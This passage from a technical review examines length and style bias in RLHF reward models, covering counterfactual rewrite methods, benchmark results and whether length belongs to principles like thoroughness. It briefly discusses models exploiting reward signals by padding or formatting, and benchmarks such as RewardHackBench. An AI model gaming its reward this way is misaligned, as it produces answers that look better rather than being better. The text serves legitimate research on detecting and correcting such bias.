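In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) focus on length. From a collection of 699,000 preference pairs, they sampled 50,000 in which the preferred response was clearly longer. GPT-4o-mini then wrote variants of the responses. Some kept the meaning but changed the length, for example by adding or removing filler, while others kept the length but changed the content, for example by removing details or substituting facts.

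The first type diagnoses length bias. When a reward model scores a long response A above a short response B, the researchers replace A with A′, which has A's content at B's length, and also try variants of B. If more than half of these replacements reverse the ranking, they conclude that length caused the original ranking. By this test, 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47%) were biased.

For each biased pair, they trained the reward model to prefer B to A′, and to prefer A to a version of equal length with worse content. This produced 412,286 training examples.

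A reversal doesn't prove that length was the cause. Shortening A may remove details that made it better, and when two scores are nearly equal, almost any edit can reverse their order. The label that B beats A′ therefore depends on a reward model's changed choice and on the assumption that A′ preserves A's content.

The results below are for a small reward model based on OpenLLaMA-3B:

| Test | Before | After |
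|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 48.6% | 50.6% |
| RewardBench, Chat | 71.8% | 49.1% |
| RewardBench, Safety | 33.4% | 52.9% |
| Chatbot Arena pairs in which people chose a much shorter response | 24.9% | 49.3% |

Choosing at random would score 50% on each test. The retrained model no longer consistently favored longer responses, but it also lost most of its ability to identify the better chat response. Before retraining, it may have relied mainly on length to do this, and the new training didn't teach it another method that worked on these tests.

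An assistant trained with the new reward model still did better than one trained with the original. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat on AlpacaEval, its raw win rate was 32.6%, up from 28.5%, and its length-controlled win rate was 37.2%, up from 19.0%. Its answers were also 45% shorter. The reward model may have learned something useful that RewardBench doesn't measure, or a small assistant may make fewer mistakes when it writes less.

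### Using edited responses as a probe

*DynaCF* keeps the human labels and uses edited responses to weight each original pair. It trains on pairs from HelpSteer3, a public dataset. Fixed rules remove Markdown, repetition and filler from the preferred response, replace confident or flattering phrases with neutral ones, and shorten the response if it is much longer than the other one. Separate rules for mathematics and code protect equations and working programs.

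During training, the current reward model scores the pair before and after each edit. Let m be the preferred response's lead in score and m′ its lead after an edit. The pair's sensitivity, s, and its weight in the training loss are

s = average of |m − m′| + μ·(share of edits that make m′ negative)

weight = max(0.1, 1 − s)

where μ sets the penalty for a reversed choice. If the lead is 1.2 at first and two edits reduce it to 0.9 and 0.7, the average change is 0.4 and the pair gets a weight of 0.6. If an edit reduces the lead from 1.2 to −0.1, the change alone is 1.3, so the weight falls to its minimum of 0.1.

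On RM-Bench, the method raised accuracy on Hard pairs and left it almost unchanged on Easy ones:

| Reward model | Training | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Standard | 91.3% | 41.3% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | DynaCF | 91.1% | 50.0% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Standard | 90.3% | 49.8% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | DynaCF | 90.4% | 54.4% | 74.2% |

This training shows no sign of overcorrection, unlike the length curve, which made FsfairX favor plainer answers. But both models still did much better when the better response had the more elaborate style, so they kept a strong preference for elaborate style.

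When the researchers computed every pair's sensitivity only once, before training, overall accuracy on RM-Bench fell to 66.4%, lower than with standard training. An untrained reward model hasn't yet developed the preferences that the probe is supposed to detect.

In another ablation, they trained directly on the edited pairs, keeping the original labels. Average accuracy over three benchmarks fell from 74.9% to 74.4%, and to 73.8% when the edited pairs counted for more. Both figures are above the 71.9% for standard training. The drop may come from edits that removed something useful, which could make the original label wrong. Such edits can also affect a probe, but the probe only reduces a pair's weight and doesn't teach a wrong preference.

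Reducing the weight of response pairs can still distort what the reward model learns about principles. If a response won because of its detail and an edit removes some of that detail, its lead over the other response shrinks and the pair counts for less. Across a dataset, this could weaken the evidence that people value thoroughness.

### Adding suspect habits to rejected responses

He and colleagues used RewardExplainer, their tool for proposing and testing explanations of a reward model's scores, to decide which habits to train against. For each reward model, they took 50 preference pairs and kept an explanation only if the model disagreed with the human choice and the proposed behavior passed both rewriting tests. GPT-5.5 then combined and filtered the results.

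For one model, RM-Mistral-7B, this produced six habits: padding, prestigious language, repeating the user's context, mentioning extra applications, assertive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty. For each habit, the researchers sampled 500 human-labeled pairs, had GPT-4o add the habit to the rejected response, and kept the original label.

A separate call to GPT-4o checked that the habit was present only in the rewritten response and that the preferred response was still better. After this check and a length filter, 775 of about 3,000 pairs remained. The researchers mixed them with an equal number of ordinary pairs and retrained the model. For comparison, they also trained it on the same total number of ordinary pairs:

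| Reward model | Test | Original | More ordinary pairs | With altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |

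The comparison with ordinary pairs separates the effect of the altered responses from that of extra training. On RewardHackBench, a test of whether superficial tricks mislead a reward model, ordinary pairs alone produced more than half of the improvement for each model. On JudgeBiasBench, the altered pairs produced most of the improvement for FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B. Accuracy on JudgeBench, a more general test, changed by less than two points in every case.

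In the new pairs, the response with the habit is always the rejected one. Retraining on such pairs by Bharadwaj and colleagues made reward models undervalue structure. Mixing in ordinary pairs may limit this problem. Testing the retrained models on pairs in which people prefer the response with the habit would show whether it does.

### Choosing the attributes and checking the rewrites

The methods differ in who decides which attributes matter and who checks the rewrites:

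| Method | Who or what chooses the attributes | Check on the rewrites | Source of the new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crome | A language model, separately for each prompt | A language model | Rule |
| Kim and colleagues | The researchers | Length ranges and a trained classifier | Rule based on a reward model's reversed choices |
| DynaCF | The researchers | Word overlap and preserved numbers | No new labels |
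| RewardExplainer | Tests on the reward model, then GPT-5.5 | GPT-4o | Original human label, kept by rule |

Choosing the attributes requires judging what makes a response good. In one of Crome's examples, a user asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. The language model lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as the attributes that matter, although Srivastava and colleagues elsewhere describe length and formatting as spurious. Format is a sensible criterion when the user has asked for a table, but training on such pairs teaches the reward model to reward formatting as well as content.

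RewardExplainer's list raises the opposite concern, because its description of precise statements of uncertainty covers precise ranges and caveats in general. The response in its example invents a confidence level of 80–90%, which a reward model should not reward. But a reward model trained against precise ranges and caveats might also penalize a response that honestly reports a known margin of error, and a researcher would then infer too low a weight on honesty.

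Automatic checks can miss off-target changes. To make an answer about global warming less clear, Crome's rewriter deleted the explanation of how greenhouse gases trap heat and an example about clearing forests. The new version passed the check even though it was also shorter and less complete. Training on this pair would teach the reward model to prefer the original, but the pair doesn't separate the effect of clarity from that of completeness or length.

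Kim and colleagues used a classifier to check whether rewrites preserved or changed the meaning as intended, and it removed about 1% or less of each type of rewrite. The rewriter may have been very reliable, or the classifier may have been too lenient. Human ratings of a random sample could show which explanation is right.

Using GPT-4o to both write and check the pairs creates another problem. If GPT-4o favors prestigious language, it may rate a polished rejected response as the better one, and the filter will discard that pair. The training set would then lack the pairs in which polish is most persuasive.

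### Labels that don't show how much a principle counts

Labels assigned by rule show which response should win, but not by how much. Suppose people give accuracy a weight of 1.0 and conciseness a weight of 0.2. They would choose a response that is one unit more accurate 73% of the time and one that is one unit more concise 55% of the time, and we could infer the weights from these percentages. Crome's rule labels the better version as the winner every time in both cases, so its labels don't indicate which attribute matters more.

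A reward model trained only on such labels could keep reducing its loss by increasing both weights. The training set also includes the original UltraFeedback pairs, which contain information about relative importance. But that information comes from a language model's scores, not from people's choices, and the pairs also contain the original correlations with length. Crome's language model assigns each attribute an importance score, such as 0.3 for accuracy and 0.1 for conciseness, but the training loss doesn't use these scores.

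Srivastava and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, the error in the recovered weights depends mainly on the number of relevant attributes and the number of rewritten pairs, and grows only logarithmically with the number of surface features. A researcher could therefore tolerate many unknown surface features.

However, the theorem assumes that the regression receives the size of each difference in true reward, which the rule-based labels don't provide. It also assumes that changing a relevant attribute never changes a surface feature. This assumption fails whenever making a response more thorough also makes it longer.

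The main evaluations of these methods measure how accurately reward models choose between responses, how robust they are to surface changes, or how well they select or train an assistant's answers. They don't test whether the inferred principle weights move closer to people's. *DynaCF* reports that surface edits change the retrained model's scores less and reverse fewer of its choices. Style therefore has less effect, but the model may still balance the principles incorrectly.

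Accuracy can improve while that balance gets worse. Suppose people's true weights are 0.8 for honesty, 0.2 for thoroughness and 0 for length, and that differences in the three features are independent and normally distributed:

| Reward model | Honesty | Thoroughness | Length | Agreement with the true ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 80.0% |
| After retraining | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 82.8% |

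Retraining removes the length bias and raises accuracy by almost three points. But the original model correctly weighted honesty four times as heavily as thoroughness, and the retrained model weights them equally.

Researchers could detect this error by having people compare the four versions of each response, then checking whether the reward model's score differences match the weights estimated from people's choices. A cheaper test would use artificial labels generated from known weights, as in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment. Researchers could train reward models on those labels with and without each method, then compare the weights inferred from each model with the known weights.

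## When length and style belong to the principle

Researchers who compare a reward model's principle weights with people's must decide what the weights should include. Thorough answers need more words, lists can make instructions easier to follow, and some users ask for a warm reply. Removing the effect of length and style in such cases also removes part of what the principle covers, and researchers disagree about whether that part belongs in the weight.

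### The case for removing form

Scale AI controls for length, formatting and loading time because it wants its ranking to reflect what models can do rather than "superficial aspects of presentation". On its platform, responses 2,000 tokens shorter than the one they were compared with won 20% of the time, and responses 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time.

Surge AI, which sells human-labeled data and so has a commercial interest in the question, criticizes Chatbot Arena more bluntly. It describes the voters as random internet users who skim for two seconds and pick a favorite without checking any facts. On this view, the easiest way for a model to climb the ranking is to produce eye-catching responses.

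Adding words and bold text requires no extra knowledge, so a model can easily exploit a reward for length or style. People may also regret choices that depended on these features. The crowdworkers in Wu and Aji's experiment rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones, and presumably would not have done so had they noticed the errors. *Style Outweighs Substance* raises a similar concern about language-model judges, finding that their preferences do not correlate with concrete measures of alignment.

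### The case for counting form

In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert objects to treating style as superficial. He calls style "a never-ending source of human value" and says it is intertwined with the information itself. He gives *Sapiens* as an example of how a book that retells familiar material well can become a bestseller. He would consider training on human feedback valuable even if it only made models more fun to use.

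Style in this sense can also mean fewer words. Lambert attributes the high Chatbot Arena scores of Meta's Llama 3 models to a more fun personality, and describes the models as more succinct and clever than others of the time.

He also prints two answers to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?", one from before a model's preference training and one from after. The first is continuous prose. The second contains similar information but is longer and has labeled lists of applications and challenges, so a reader who only wants to know the challenges can find them faster.

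Lambert accepts that this has drawbacks. Longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who judge them quickly, and training too hard for chat preferences can make a model worse at mathematics or coding.

Arena's position combines parts of both views. When LMSYS introduced style control, it said that style's strong effect made sense because, to people, "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". In the version of that announcement on Arena's own site, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang imagine a model A that gives correct but terse answers and a model B that gives less accurate answers that are long, detailed and well formatted. They conclude that A is better on substance and B on style, and that no single ranking can express both facts. They also say that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation.

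To correct for length, Zhao and colleagues train their reward model toward zero correlation with a length-based prediction. But they question whether the true correlation is zero, since people often prefer detailed explanations and sometimes ask for them.

### Total and direct effects

Much of this disagreement is about whether a principle weight should measure the total effect, including the effect through length, or only the direct effect at a fixed length.

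Suppose each unit of thoroughness adds 0.2 to the log-odds of winning at a fixed length. It also usually makes a response 0.6 units longer, and each unit of length adds 0.5:

total effect = 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5

The total effect is the relevant number for a developer who is considering telling a model to be more thorough with no limit on length. A response that is one unit more thorough would win about 62% of the time against an otherwise equal rival. The direct effect is the relevant number if the answer has to fit in a fixed space, such as a phone notification, where the more thorough response would win about 55% of the time.

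Choosing the total effect doesn't commit a developer to rewarding length. The table compares two ways of scoring a response, where T is thoroughness and L is length, both measured from a short, shallow answer:

| Response | T | L | Score of 0.2·T + 0.5·L | Score of 0.5·T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough, usual length | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Thorough, compact | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Shallow, padded | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |

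The first score predicts people's choices in this example. The second weights thoroughness by its total effect and gives padding no weight, so training an assistant on it wouldn't reward padding, as long as the measure of thoroughness doesn't itself rise with padding. However, the second score predicts choices less accurately for compact and padded responses.

The total effect also depends on who writes the responses. If a model writes more densely and adds only 0.2 units of length per unit of thoroughness, the total effect falls to 0.3, even though people's tastes haven't changed. If length is a confounder instead of a mediator, the effect of adding thoroughness is only 0.2, but a regression that omits length would still give about 0.5.

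In Scale AI's ranking, some models, including OpenAI's o3, did not consistently format their answers in Markdown when accessed through their APIs. Controlling for Markdown alone moved o3 from ninth place to fifth. The controlled ranking is more useful to a company that plans to fix the formatting, while the uncontrolled ranking is more useful to one that would show users the same plain text.

Controlling for a consequence of quality can remove some of the quality you want to measure. Scale AI found that versions of Claude with extended reasoning beat those without it on difficult prompts. Reasoning also makes users wait longer. If slower answers are often better because of the reasoning, the coefficient on loading time includes some of that benefit, and controlling for loading time subtracts it from the slower models' scores.

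### Principles defined by form

Holding length constant makes little sense for a principle about length. If a researcher measures concision by counting words, the concision score and the length control contain the same information, so no amount of data can separate their weights.

A better definition of concision is how much a response conveys for its length. On suitable scales, the concision score could be C = I − L, where I is information and L is length. Suppose people gain 0.6 from each unit of information and lose 0.2 for each unit of length:

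preference = 0.6·I − 0.2·L

A regression on concision and length describes the same people as

preference = 0.6·C + 0.4·L

while a regression on concision and information gives

preference = 0.2·C + 0.4·I

A response of fixed length can become more concise only by conveying more information, so the weight of 0.6 measures how much people like information. The regression even gives length a positive weight, although these people dislike length. If the regression holds information constant instead, a response becomes more concise by getting shorter, and the weight of 0.2 measures what most people mean by a taste for concision. A regression should therefore control for content when it estimates the weight of a principle like concision.

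Clarity comes partly from word choice and the order of ideas and partly from headings and lists, so controlling for formatting leaves only the first part. Warmth similarly depends on tone. Arena's *Sentiment Control* reports that very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and suggests that people may find a neutral tone disengaged or unhelpful, especially in creative or open-ended tasks. It also warns that a positive tone may accompany better answers. A researcher may need to control for tone when estimating the weight on accuracy, but shouldn't when estimating the weight on warmth.

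Many other principles call for content that takes up space. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study of models trained with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. Criteria that required something to be present carried 90.2% of the rubric weight. Responses that met more of these criteria tended to be longer, but there was no such relationship for criteria that required something to be absent.

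Principles can also conflict because they favor different lengths. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, told three language models to adopt one of twelve qualities, such as "concise" or "expert". One of the three, Qwen3-8B, then compared each response with one written without that instruction. It judged the responses written to be concise as more expert in only 25.6% of comparisons and more helpful in 23.2%. Instructions to be expert or detailed usually made responses longer.

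They then asked a small Llama model for both qualities at once:

| Instruction | More concise than the neutral response | More expert than the neutral response |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 81% | 28% |
| Be expert | 48% | 71% |
| Be concise and expert | 48% | 71% |

Adding "expert" canceled the effect of "concise". The model may be unable to write both briefly and expertly, or the judge may have scored longer responses as more expert. Either way, preference pairs made with a model and judge like these would contain few responses that score well on both principles.

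### Why one correction doesn't fit every request

How much of the length effect belongs to a principle depends on the request. In *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians submitted their own medical questions and chose between two models' answers. They gave written reasons for about 10% of their votes. Depth and detail made up 75% of the reasons for clinical documentation requests, while presentation and clarity made up 60% for communication with patients. A correction that removed credit for length would affect documentation requests most, and a correction for formatting would most affect requests about communicating with patients. The percentages are imprecise because there were only 153 reasons across all categories.

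A uniform correction can also make a reward model worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes earlier results for two methods, balancing lengths in the training data and giving the reward model a separate output for length. Both weakened the link between reward and length but lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favored the longer response.

Preferences about length vary between people as well as between requests. Chen and colleagues found that PRISM participants who asked for longer answers gave length more weight in their ratings, and those who asked for shorter answers gave it less. Most participants supplied too little data for a personal correction, though these differences make one appealing. Personal information improved predictions of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from using a stronger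 model for everyone.

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, ranked language models separately for each of 115 active Chatbot Arena users. The users' rankings had an average correlation with the overall ranking of only 0.04 under the Bradley-Terry method and 0.43 under Elo. Differences in taste probably explain only part of this disagreement. Users averaged 59 distinct prompts spread over about 20 models, so each model appeared in only about six of a typical user's comparisons. With so few comparisons, even users with similar tastes would get different rankings by chance.

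Larger groups give firmer evidence. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 108,000 comparisons from Scale AI's platform. Users' professions affected which models they preferred, even after a regression accounted for style and topic. On coding tasks, software engineers rated the Claude 4.5 models higher than other users did. The study measured preferences between models, so it doesn't show whether engineers want shorter or plainer answers.

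### Readers with time and expertise

If people reward length only because they are hurried or can't check an answer, careful experts should reward it less. MedArena's clinicians come close to being such experts. They took a median of 55 seconds to compare two answers to their own questions, and 62% had at least five years of licensed experience.

Their preferred answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804. Wu and colleagues then fitted a Bradley-Terry model with style features:

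| Feature | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 0.631 | 0.297 to 1.008 |
| Lists | −0.399 | −0.751 to −0.053 |
| Length | 0.118 | −0.073 to 0.322 |
| Citations | 0.113 | −0.096 to 0.316 |
| Headers | 0.085 | −0.057 to 0.219 |

They conclude that length does not meaningfully contribute to perceived quality once the model accounts for other factors, but they have too little data to support that. The interval for length includes both zero and 0.249, the coefficient LMSYS found for ordinary Chatbot Arena voters with a similar measure. Clinicians may therefore reward length less than the public does, or just as much. The opposite signs for bold text and lists may also be unreliable, because the two often appear together and errors in their coefficients would tend to offset each other.

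Most clinicians also didn't have time to read everything. Two answers of about 4,000 characters each contain roughly 1,300 words together, which take more than five minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Only about a tenth of the comparisons lasted that long. An expert can skim a medical answer well, but may still use bold text or length as a guide to what it contains.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce work at three intended levels of quality for 30 legal tasks. Practicing lawyers picked the version meant to be better about 67% of the time. But that version was also longer in 99.3% of pairs, so the lawyers could have been responding to quality, length or both. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't separate these explanations.

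In medicine, language-model judges clearly tend to rank longer answers higher. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in the judges' rankings on one set of questions and 1.66 to 3.00 places on a set of conversations. The analysis compared answers to the same question and accounted for which model wrote them, but it did not hold the answers' content constant, so these estimates are closer to total effects than to the controlled coefficient for clinicians.

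None of these studies measured what happened after people chose an answer. A stronger test would vary length and content separately, give experts enough time to read both answers in full, and ask for their preference again after they had used the answer.

### What to report with a principle weight

A single number leaves readers to guess which effect it measures. For the thoroughness example, a researcher could report:

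| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended effect | Total effect, because the assistant will have no length limit |
| Reason responses differ in length | More thorough answers needed more words, so length is a mediator |
| Control | Length difference, in standard deviations |
| Weight without the control | 0.49, or 11 percentage points |
| Weight with the control | 0.20, or 5 percentage points |
| Overlap | Correlation of 0.6; the more thorough response is shorter in 30% of pairs |

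The percentage points are average marginal effects. The uncontrolled weight is 0.49 instead of 0.50 because of the change of scale in logistic regression.

The second row matters most, because the same two weights would support a different conclusion if length were a confounder. The researcher should give evidence for that row, such as how the models were prompted or what happened when someone rewrote the responses. The researcher should also report the formula for the length difference and any formatting or tone features included in the control, since each can change the result. If the data mix several kinds of request, separate weights for each kind are more informative than an average.

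For a principle such as concision, the researcher should also report how they held content constant. When almost no pairs separate a principle from length, as in JudgmentBench, the researcher should report the combined effect of the two and leave the direct effect blank.
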